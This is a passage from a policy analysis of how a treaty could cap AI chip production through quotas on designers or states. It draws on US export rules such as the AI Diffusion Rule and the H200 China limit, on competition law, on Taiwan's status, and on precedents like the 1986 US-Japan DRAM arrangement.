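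Inspectors would also have to trace each designer's ownership up to its parent company. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, recently gained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. An inspector would need to know that Annapurna's orders count against Amazon. The US semiconductor trade association, SIA (2025), asked the bureau to let wholly owned subsidiaries of US companies share their parent's approved status. Under a quota, companies might instead argue that their subsidiaries are separate designers, because each could then claim its own allowance. Giving the whole corporate group one allowance would remove that incentive.

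### Chips that their designer never sells

Server makers and cloud companies have invoices for what they buy from Nvidia. An inspector could compare TSMC's deliveries to Nvidia with Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia's sales with its customers' purchases. Nvidia also publishes its revenue every quarter, so it would have trouble hiding a large number of extra chips from investors as well as inspectors.

A cloud company that uses its own accelerators leaves only the first part of this trail. TSMC or Broadcom bills it for the chips, and an assembler such as Celestica bills it for the racks. The cloud company then keeps the chips and uses them for its own models or rents out computing time on them. A customer's bill for a month of computing does not show how many chips were used, so if the company under-reported its chips, no buyer's records would reveal it. Google is a partial exception because it also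 supplies TPUs to outside buyers.

A quota would therefore have to count in-house accelerators when they leave the packager, whether or not they are sold. Inspectors could check the number again in the data centre, where a US rule of November 2026 already measures computing power regardless of sales. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the computing power of about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, and the rule can cover chips already installed if the operator starts using them for such customers.

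The November rule measures only the computing power that particular customers can use. To check Google's quota, inspectors would need to count every TPU, including those Google keeps for its own research. Cloud companies treat the size of their fleets as a commercial secret, so they would probably resist such a count more strongly than Nvidia would resist an audit of its sales.

### When a new chip is twice as fast

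The foundry example used an invented cap of 2.1 million accelerators a year, each as powerful as two H100s. Suppose the treaty divides this cap among three designers, giving 1.4 million to A, 0.5 million to B and 0.2 million to C. Each then replaces its accelerator with one twice as fast. The table shows what they could make under a quota counted in chips and under one counted in TPP. All figures are in millions, and computing power is in H100-equivalents.

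| Designer | Chips before | Computing power before | Computing power after, under a chip quota | Chips after, under a TPP quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 1.05 |

As in the foundry example, only the TPP quota keeps the total at 4.2 million H100-equivalents.

Designers rarely release new models at the same moment, and a chip quota would favour whichever was first. If only A doubled its chips' performance, the total would rise to 7 million H100-equivalents and A's share from 67% to 80%. B and C could catch up only by making their own chips faster. A TPP quota would keep A's share at 67%, but A would still have reason to improve its chips, because customers will pay more for the same computing power if it uses less electricity or comes with more memory.

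During a changeover, A would sell both models. Its TPP allowance would then work like a budget:

(old chips × 2) + (new chips × 4) ≤ 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

If A sold 800,000 old chips, it would have used 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 1.2 million would be enough for 300,000 new ones.

A designer is better placed than a foundry to hold a quota measured in total processing performance (TPP), because it knows how fast the chip should run before the foundry starts the first wafer. But the designer also decides what speed to advertise, so it could fit more chips within its quota by understating that speed, unless an independent laboratory tested the finished chip.

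### Room for new designers

A designer that starts after the cap begins, like a new foundry, would get nothing from a quota based on past output. The treaty could set aside a reserve for such companies. In the invented example, a 5% reserve would be 105,000 accelerators, with 70,000 coming from A, 25,000 from B and 10,000 from C. Newcomers could also buy quota from existing holders, but Nvidia or Google might refuse to sell to a future rival. Auctioning the reserve would let newcomers buy quota without a rival's consent, although large cloud companies could outbid a start-up.

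The US list of approved designers shows how a regulator might decide who qualifies for the reserve. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers companies that have designed chips or have credible plans to do so. It looks at their ownership, their export record and their relationships with other companies. A treaty could also give newcomers temporary access to the reserve, much as applicants have authorised status while the bureau reviews them.

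Whether a designer qualifies matters increasingly to foundries. In November 2026 the bureau left them fewer ways to show that a chip is not a controlled AI chip when its designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A new quota holder would reduce everyone else's share unless the cap rose, whereas adding a company to the US list takes nothing from those already on it. "Credible plans" would probably be too weak a test, since any company that wanted accelerators could hire a design partner and announce a chip. Cloud companies and AI developers without their own chip would have an especially good reason to do this, because they would otherwise depend on the existing holders. A stricter treaty might require newcomers to have a finished design and a foundry's agreement to make it, and to return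 any permits they had not used within the year.

A new designer also needs prototypes before it has anything to sell. Foundries often make these on multi-project wafers, which carry several customers' designs and produce a few hundred dies of each. SIA asked the bureau to exempt such wafers from the due-diligence rule, if necessary with a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user on a production run. SIA argued that these small batches could not support AI applications.

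A quota could include a similar exemption, but 600 dies would be too many for large accelerators. If each performed like an H100, together they would have more than 37 times the computing power at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring a cluster. An exemption limited by total TPP instead of the number of dies would let a designer test its chip without gaining a useful AI cluster outside the quota.

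### The 50% limit on exports to China

The United States already has one limit that in effect applies to each designer separately. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The policy covers chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

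The US total counts shipments from the product's first commercial shipment in the country to the date of the licence application, so the limit is cumulative, not annual. A hypothetical designer that has shipped 800,000 of one chip to US customers may export half that number, 400,000, to China in all. If it has already exported 300,000, a new application can cover at most 100,000 more. Shipping another 200,000 to US customers would raise the limit by 100,000.

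The rule's introduction describes the limit in terms of product shipped, while the binding text uses TPP. For a single chip model, the result is the same because every chip being compared has the same TPP. The results could differ if an exporter combined several models in one application.

The exporter certifies its own compliance. It gives the bureau the number of chips shipped in the United States, their specifications and evidence that it will respect the 50% limit. It must also certify that the exports will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users, so Nvidia has to vouch for how TSMC uses its production lines. An independent laboratory tests each shipment to confirm the chips' performance but does not audit the sales figures. The bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certification by any method it considers appropriate.

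Customs records can help check the export figure. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the bureau still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before export. The US sales figure depends more on the exporter's own records, and a company would gain by overstating its sales, whereas under a production cap it would gain by understating them.

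A more basic difference from a production quota is that the limit rises whenever US sales do. It also suits companies that sell their chips rather than keep them. A cloud company that kept every accelerator for itself might have no shipments to US customers, and because the limit is half of those shipments, it would be unable to export any.

Few chips were delivered for several months. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, although US licences covered a wider group of buyers by then. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China approved the imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside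 the mainland.

Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved ten buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs, so Nvidia probably did not record most of that stock as sales that quarter.

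US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, so chips stored there would already count towards the 50% limit. If all 600,000 chips left the United States under the January policy, Nvidia must have shown that it had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to US customers. The rule requires Nvidia to give the bureau that figure but not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether Nvidia was close to the limit.

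On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington had announced its new rule on remote access the day before. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Morrison Foerster do not list the 50% limit among the provisions that the new rule changed, so it appears to remain in force for any exporter that applies for a licence.

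## How would a quota on states work, and can a treaty bypass them?

Under a state quota, each government would divide its share of the world cap among its own firms, and the other treaty members would not deal with TSMC or Nvidia. If the firms together made more chips than that share allowed, their government would have broken the treaty, even if a single firm was to blame.

Governments would first negotiate each country's share, which they could base on past output, population, the size of the economy or bargaining power. Each government would then divide its share among companies in its own way. This second step, sub-allocation, is ordinary domestic regulation. It would hardly matter in Taiwan, because TSMC would receive nearly the whole share and the quota would work much like a foundry quota. Sub-allocation would be harder in the United States if the country's share covered chip designs,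 because Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Meta would all want part of it.

### Dividing a national share

Suppose a government's share is 600,000 accelerators a year. Its three chip companies, X, Y and Z, made 500,000, 200,000 and 100,000 in the year before the cap. (These figures are invented, as are the bids below.) If the government goes by past output, each firm's allowance is

national share × the firm's past output ÷ all firms' past output.

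X therefore gets 375,000, Y 150,000 and Z 75,000. Every firm loses a quarter of its output, which makes the method easy to defend to existing firms. Newcomers get nothing, as they would under a designer quota based on past output.

The government could auction the permits instead. Say Y offers $8,000 per accelerator for 250,000 permits, X offers $5,000 for 400,000 and Z offers $3,000 for 100,000. The government fills the highest bid first, so Y gets its 250,000, X gets the remaining 350,000 and Z gets none. If both winners pay the lowest successful bid, the government collects $3 billion. An auction needs no baseline year, but the richest firm could buy most of the permits unless the government limited how many each bidder could hold.

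Licensing gives officials more control, because they would decide each application separately and could attach conditions, such as security standards for the data centre that receives the chips. But if they approved applications in the order they arrived until the share ran out, every firm would have a reason to apply early and for more than it needed.

In a country with two or three chipmakers, a ministry could also tell each one how many chips to make. Japanese ministries long steered whole industries through such "administrative guidance", which had no binding legal force but was usually followed. Guidance is quick and needs no new law, but other treaty members could not look up each firm's quota. A firm might also be unable to prove later that its government had ordered it to limit output, which can matter a great deal in a competition case.

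### Fabricated, designed or installed

The treaty first has to specify which country a chip belongs to. The table shows, in millions, how the invented cap of 2.1 million accelerators from the earlier examples would be divided among countries under three rules. These figures are also invented, although China's share of fabrication and design is close to the 14% that DIGITIMES forecasts for SMIC in 2027.

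| Country | Fabricated there | Designed by its companies | Installed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| United States | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| China | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If governments based their shares on where factories had made the chips, Taiwan would hold about three quarters of the cap. This would tend to keep the industry where it is. If TSMC finished an American factory able to make 600,000 accelerators a year while the US share was still 200,000, two thirds of the factory's capacity would stand idle unless Taiwan gave up part of its share. Taiwan would have little reason to help its most valuable industry move abroad.

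Counting by design would give the United States 86% and Taiwan nothing, unless the treaty credited some of Google's TPUs to Google's Taiwanese partner MediaTek. This method would also need a test of a company's nationality. US export rules use the place where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Under the rule of November 2026, for example, designers based in Israel, unlike those in Taiwan, cannot qualify as "authorised" and must already have full approval to avoid disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A headquarters test is easy to apply, but moving a headquarters is much easier than moving a foundry.

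Countries that build data centres without making or designing chips, such as the Gulf states, would get a share only if the treaty counted installed chips. But installation is a poor basis for a production cap, because foundries could keep making chips for storage and none would count until they were installed. A chip installed in Malaysia may also belong to an American company that rents it to customers in a third country.

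South Korea and the Netherlands would get very little under any of the three rules. But the supply chain depends on Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines, so both governments could reasonably ask for something in return for their cooperation.

The treaty has to apply the same counting rule to every state. If it counted Taiwan's chips by where they are designed and America's by where they are made, 1.6 million American-designed chips made in Taiwan would count against neither country.

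### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government once set national ceilings on AI chips, though not on making them. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, could get chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal, as could Macau. Every other country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP, which in H100s is

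790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The bureau began counting exports against the ceilings on 1 January 2025. It presented the allocations as part of a three-year plan and declined to set amounts for later years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

All the middle-tier countries had the same ceiling, whatever their size. India and Malta could each import 50,000 H100s, so Malta's allowance per person was more than 2,000 times India's. Ten members of the European Union, including Germany and France, were in the top tier, while the other 17, including Poland, had ceilings.

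A treaty member would hold its own quota, but the United States controlled these countries' quotas through licences. It applied a presumption of approval until a country reached its ceiling and a policy of denial afterwards. The Polish government had no say in which Polish companies got chips. It could only offer the United States certain assurances, and its ceiling would then double to 1.58 billion TPP.

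Any buyer outside the bottom tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national ceiling. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, and the buyer could not have a parent company in the bottom tier. Thirty buyers using this exemption in full would have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the national ceiling.

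Companies that met strict security requirements could get much more. One kind of approval, open to companies from the top two tiers, gave a company its own allowance in a particular country, of up to about 320,000 H100s according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules, shoots down reports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that these allowances were separate from the country's. A single approved company could therefore have had more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in that country combined.

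The other kind of approval, for companies from the top tier, restricted where a company could put its chips but set no fixed limit on their number. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 25% in the middle tier, or 7% in any one middle-tier country. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have installed up to 250,000 of them in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Poland. Both limits would have doubled if the company had doubled its fleet.

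The rule therefore did not cap the number of chips in any country. It limited how many chips unapproved buyers could get, which gave buyers a reason to seek approval. A production cap could not exempt so many chips, because each exempt chip would add to world output.

### The arguments about it

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on the grounds that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of chips. A government that controls where the chips go has some control over where anyone can build such models. The bureau accepted that companies abroad needed large numbers of chips if the world was to benefit from AI. But every export, even to an ally, carried some risk of theft or diversion, and public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

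*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a practical reason for setting export controls as national totals. By setting ceilings, the United States in effect admitted that it could not police every shipment, and tried instead to reduce the surplus of chips abroad that might reach China. A running total is also much easier to keep than a record of where each chip ends up. If smugglers had taken every licensed chip in a country without assurances or approved companies, they would have got about 50,000, plus whatever came in under the small-order exemption. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the ceilings and the checks on foundries as complementary, because the ceilings close national loopholes and the checks close industrial ones.

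An unnamed source complained to The National (2025), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that the caps would catch many GPUs used for games, health care and scientific research, which had nothing to do with frontier AI. The complaint seems weakest for games, because Perkins Coie describe an exemption that appears to cover chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A hospital or university using data-centre chips would have had a better case, although it could still buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The National also reports that CSIS expected the rule to be a net negative for middle-tier countries planning a lot of data-centre capacity.

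The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". For a treaty, the damage to relations is the most serious of these objections. Washington had chosen the tiers and ceilings on its own, whereas treaty members would negotiate theirs. But some countries would still get small shares, and they would have to accept them formally by signing the treaty.

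The experience is weak evidence of whether governments would accept a cap on output. Under the rule, a chip that Poland could not buy would have gone to another customer, probably an American one, and TSMC would have made just as many chips. Nvidia and the US government could both accept that more easily than a cut in production.

### Repeal and replacement

The announcement came on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody found out whether the ceilings would have worked or whether the small-order exemption would have made them ineffective.

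The rule nevertheless stayed in US regulations until it was formally rescinded on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. For a year and a half, the United States had national chip ceilings that its regulator had publicly promised not to enforce. Other members of a treaty would have to watch for this, because a government can stop enforcing a quota long before it repeals the law behind it.

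One draft replacement would have dropped the country ceilings and sorted orders by size. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs would have had a quick review, and larger ones would have needed authorisation before the buyer could apply for a licence. A company wanting 200,000 or more in one country would have had to promise investment in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give Washington security assurances. The Commerce Department denied that this was a return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", Tom's Hardware reports. It withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026).

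The replacement that did take effect, in November 2026, has no national ceilings either. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licences to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other restricted countries wherever they operated. The new rule added five countries and the worldwide control on data centres that serve Chinese customers. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved parties. The licences depend on who will use the chips, so a country with trusted buyers may import as many as it can get.

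### Can a treaty name TSMC or Nvidia?

A treaty could set quotas for TSMC and Nvidia in an annex, but the annex by itself would not oblige either company to do anything, because treaties bind the states that sign them. Each government would have to write the company's quota into national law, with a licence, a duty to report and a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. International inspectors visit private chemical plants, but the ban on companies making chemical weapons comes from each member's own law.

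Foundry and designer quotas would therefore both need states to enforce them. A state quota would give the government more discretion. If the treaty gave Nvidia 1.4 million accelerators, the US government would have to enforce that number, whereas if it gave the United States 1.8 million, the government could choose Nvidia's number and change it the following year.

The treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s went further than this. It allowed the Community's executive to set production quotas for individual steel companies in a crisis and to fine those that exceeded them. The European Commission used this power from 1980, without waiting for each national parliament to pass a quota law. But the members had already accepted a common executive and a court that could overrule their governments, and a treaty between the United States and China would almost certainly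 start without either.

Existing US law would cover only some of the chips under a national quota. Export law applies when a chip leaves the country or moves between parties abroad. If Intel made an accelerator in Arizona and Microsoft installed it in Texas, export law would not apply. A binding quota on chips that stay in the country would probably need a new act of Congress.

### How Washington reaches foreign factories

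Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can apply to a chip made abroad, including in Taiwan, even if the chip never enters the United States. Perkins Coie describes two ways this happens. The chip may be the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. Or the plant that makes it, or a major component of that plant, may be a direct product of such technology. TSMC's lines depend on American machines, so in practice the rule covers its accelerators.

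For advanced AI chips, the rule once applied mainly to those going to China and certain other destinations. The Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere. When the bureau removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept this worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

The US government may require a licence for any chip that comes under American law, but it does not have to. To set a quota for TSMC, the bureau would have to bring back a worldwide licence requirement and then stop issuing licences once TSMC had delivered its allowance. TSMC could still legally make more chips and store them, but it would have no reason to pay for wafers that it could not deliver.

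The US government has already cut a foreign foundry off from a major customer in this way. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, then stopped shipping to it that September. This required neither a treaty nor a new law in Taiwan.

This power is much weaker against SMIC. The rule may well legally cover SMIC's chips, since the company has used American machines too, but American officials cannot inspect a factory in Shanghai or collect a fine from it. A quota resting on US law alone would limit TSMC and leave Beijing to set any limits on Chinese production. China might welcome a limit on its rivals' chips, but it would have no assurance that Washington would keep the limit in place. The Diffusion Rule, for example, was effectively abandoned within four months of its publication, after a change of president.

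### When limiting output is a cartel

If the companies agreed on limits among themselves, without governments, they would risk breaking competition law. If TSMC and Samsung promised each other to make fewer AI chips, prices would rise and both would profit, which is what that law exists to prevent. US courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much like one to fix prices. The Sherman Act makes both a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for its managers. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. In the European Union, the treaty article on cartels expressly mentions agreements to "limit or control production".

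An American court would probably not accept safety as a defence for the companies. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought the results unsafe. European law is somewhat more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making their least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity. An agreement to make fewer AI chips would be harder to justify on these grounds, since buyers would pay more for fewer chips.

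The companies are in a much better legal position if a government orders them to limit output. American courts recognise a defence for firms that a foreign state has compelled to act, but encouragement or approval from the state is not enough. Compulsion can be hard to prove. In 2005, for example, American buyers sued several Chinese vitamin C producers for coordinating their export prices and volumes. The producers replied that Chinese law had required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court the same. A jury still found against them in 2013, and the judgment came to about $147 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges must consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. An appeals court ended the case in the producers' favour in 2021.

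A published law setting each firm's quota would have made that argument much shorter. If a government instructed TSMC informally, the company would be in roughly the same position as the vitamin producers, relying on an official's word that it had no choice.

A European government that received an AI chip quota should also set each firm's share itself, ideally under an EU law, because asking the firms to divide the quota would risk breaching competition law. Italian law once required the country's match manufacturers to belong to a consortium, which divided production among them through a committee made up mostly of their own representatives. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that a competition authority must set aside a national law that requires or favours a cartel. The authority could not punish the companies for what the law had required of them before it was set aside, but it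 could punish them if they continued afterwards.

American companies would also need their own government to protect them from antitrust liability. The Defense Production Act gives them a defence for some government-sponsored agreements, but Congress wrote it mainly to increase supplies for national defence, and a plan to restrict output would not fit it well. A statute that fixed each company's quota would be safer. Even then, a firm that complied with its quota could break the law by agreeing with a rival on prices or on which customers to serve.

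### Taiwan as a quota holder

If state quotas were based on where chips are fabricated, the largest would go to Taiwan, which has diplomatic relations with only about a dozen states. Beijing has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971 and regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Taiwan therefore cannot join most treaties that are open only to states. A chip treaty would need to include China to cover SMIC, but Beijing would then have to accept some form of Taiwanese participation.

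China might propose to hold Taiwan's share itself. But it does not control TSMC, and neither Taipei nor Washington would agree to give it control.

Fisheries organisations have found a better way to include Taiwan, because it has one of the world's largest high-seas fishing fleets and catch limits would achieve little without it. The 1995 UN agreement on migratory fish stocks also applies to "fishing entities", a term the negotiators chose with Taiwan in mind. Taiwan takes part in the decisions of the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, alongside China and under the name Chinese Taipei. It accepted the commission's rules through a separate written instrument instead of joining the convention as a state.

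The commission for southern bluefin tuna created a second body, the Extended Commission, so that Taiwan could join. Taiwan has belonged to it since 2002. It receives its own share of the total catch, which its government divides among Taiwanese vessels, so the arrangement works as a state quota with sub-allocation, though it isn't called one.

Members have also enforced such a limit against Taiwan, despite its unusual legal status. After evidence emerged that Taiwanese vessels had disguised some of their catch, the Atlantic tuna commission cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna limit for 2006 to 4,600 tonnes, less than a third of the previous limit.

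A chip treaty could copy the formula and allot a share to a "chip-producing entity" called Chinese Taipei. Inspections also have some precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has monitored Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although Taiwan is not a member, under an arrangement that also involves the United States. The obstacle is that Beijing cares far more about chips than about tuna. Giving Taiwan a quota of three quarters of the world's permitted AI chips would acknowledge its control over them much more visibly than a catch limit does.

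If Beijing refused, the treaty could count each chip toward the share of its designer's country, so Taiwan would not need a share. Washington could then license TSMC's deliveries under the foreign direct product rule without Taiwan signing the treaty. Inspectors would still need Taipei's permission to enter the factories, and Taipei could ask for a say over the cap in exchange.

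## What happened when governments divided national quotas among their firms?

Governments have divided national limits among their own companies, though never for AI chips. The closest case followed a 1986 trade arrangement, when Japan's government held down its companies' output of memory chips. European governments have divided limits on carbon emissions, and the United States has done the same for ozone-depleting chemicals. Members of the oil group OPEC are still responsible for what companies pump on their territory.

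### Japan's memory chips

In 1986 Japanese companies made about four fifths of the world's 256K DRAMs, the standard computer memory chip of the time. American chipmakers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad for less than a fair price. The US Commerce Department had already announced preliminary anti-dumping duties averaging nearly 40% on these chips and the next generation. The two governments settled the dispute that September. The text, which appears in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), contains no output quota. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.)

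The text does contain a promise about prices. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) agreed to monitor costs and to stop companies from exporting chips to the United States below a "company-specific fair value", which the US Commerce Department calculated every quarter. MITI had little idea how to control prices directly, so it tried to raise them by reducing the quantity exported (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*), which turned the price agreement into a limit on production.

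MITI set the limit through quarterly forecasts. It asked chipmakers and their main customers about production and demand, discussed a draft with a committee of producers, users and academics, and then urged chipmakers to keep their output in line with the final forecast. In the dispute that led to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the Japanese government said that the forecasts were not binding and that it did not assign production volumes to individual companies. It added that companies would have broken Japan's antitrust law if they had agreed on volumes among themselves.

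Japan therefore had a national total that nobody had formally divided. Suppose, using invented figures, that three companies each believed they deserved 40% of a forecast of 100 million chips. Together they would make 120 million, and MITI would have no published shares to show which company was at fault.

MITI had used firmer methods before. It set quotas on exports of transistor radios to the United States for 1960, and it could cancel the quota of a company that undercut the minimum price or shipped through another country, according to Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*. But manufacturers in Hong Kong bought Japanese transistors, built their own radios and sold them to Americans for $6 less than the Japanese ones. MITI suspended transistor exports to Hong Kong in 1962 and later capped them.

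In 1986 the chipmakers at first ignored much of the guidance. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the least cooperative. Chips flowed to Asian markets where the US price floors did not apply, and traders smuggled some into the United States from Canada and Mexico. Irwin repeats an estimate that the boot of a car could hold 25,000 chips. If each cost $2 less in Asia, a full boot would save the buyer $50,000 before the cost of the trip.

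MITI tightened its controls in early 1987. It lowered the value at which a shipment needed an export licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months. Japan blamed administration for the delays, but Irwin notes that they could "unexpectedly arise for recalcitrant firms". The ministry also asked for a 10% cut in output in February. Two such cutbacks lowered Japan's memory-chip production by a total of 20%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*.

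The Reagan administration was not satisfied, and in April 1987 it put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, televisions and other goods, $135 million for continued dumping in other countries and the rest for slow growth in foreign chip sales in Japan. It chose goods made by the large chip companies, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi. After that, Irwin writes, the companies followed MITI's directives more closely, and some officials at the ministry were reportedly pleased. By November the administration considered the dumping over and removed the tariffs it had imposed for it.

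Informal guidance did not protect Japan from a legal challenge either. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel ruled that the guidance, the price monitoring and the slow licences together amounted to an illegal restriction on exports. The panel considered it enough that companies had strong reasons to comply and that the system depended on the government. It quoted a Japanese position paper that mentioned "recently-ordered production cut-backs". In March 1989 Japan told GATT members that it would abolish the forecast committee, according to the trade news service SUNS (1989). World Trade Organization rules still ban export restrictions, so a government that enforced an AI chip quota by withholding export licences would need to rely on one of the exceptions.

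#### Prices and profits

Memory-chip prices normally fall quickly, but the price of a 256K DRAM rose 59%, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes this mainly to a boom in computer sales, but also to the production cuts, which had discouraged companies from adding capacity. MITI began to relax the cuts in June 1987, allowing 10% more 256K DRAMs and nearly 50% more of the newer 1-megabit chips. By then some customers were ordering more than they needed for fear of a shortage.

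Comparing DRAMs with EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, helps separate the two causes. The same price floors applied to EPROMs, but their price did not jump in 1988. American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had much less control over supply. A limit on Japanese output could raise DRAM prices because most non-Japanese producers had left that market.

Estimates of what the producers gained are rough. Market analysts put Japanese companies' profits on 1-megabit DRAMs at $1.2 billion in 1988, but that includes what they would have earned from the computer boom without any cutback. Irwin also reports an estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement earned foreign chipmakers $835 million and American ones $260 million, and cost chip buyers $1.2 billion. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*,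 concludes that the price floor guaranteed memory makers above-normal profits, and that about 90% of them were Japanese.

Flamm thinks the damage to buyers was larger relative to these gains. *Flawed Policy*, a review of his later book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarises his view that equipment makers lost much more from high prices than Japanese chipmakers gained. By either estimate, the United States had negotiated an agreement that made money for the companies it accused of dumping.

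The case is a limited guide to AI chips. The US government wanted higher prices, and the US chip industry's own association objected when MITI cut production to raise them, whereas the purpose of a safety cap would be to cut production. The arrangement also bound only Japan, and high prices helped the South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter the market faster. A worldwide cap would prevent such entry only if every country able to build an advanced foundry had joined it.

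### Carbon allowances in the European Union

Japan's government had to persuade its companies to make less. In the EU carbon market, which opened in January 2005, the trouble began before governments divided their national limits, because they also chose the size of those limits. A power station or factory in the scheme must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it may buy allowances or sell spare ones. For the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government wrote a national allocation plan with a total for the country and a share for each plant. Plants received nearly all allowances free. The European Commission reviewed the plans and could reject them, but the total for Europe was just the sum of the national totals.

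Few governments had measured the emissions of individual plants before, so many relied on figures and forecasts from the companies that wanted the allowances. The first verified figures came out in May 2006. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner) found that emissions in 2005 had been about 4% lower than the allowances given out. The peer-reviewed version (2008) put the gap at about 3% over 2005 and 2006 together.

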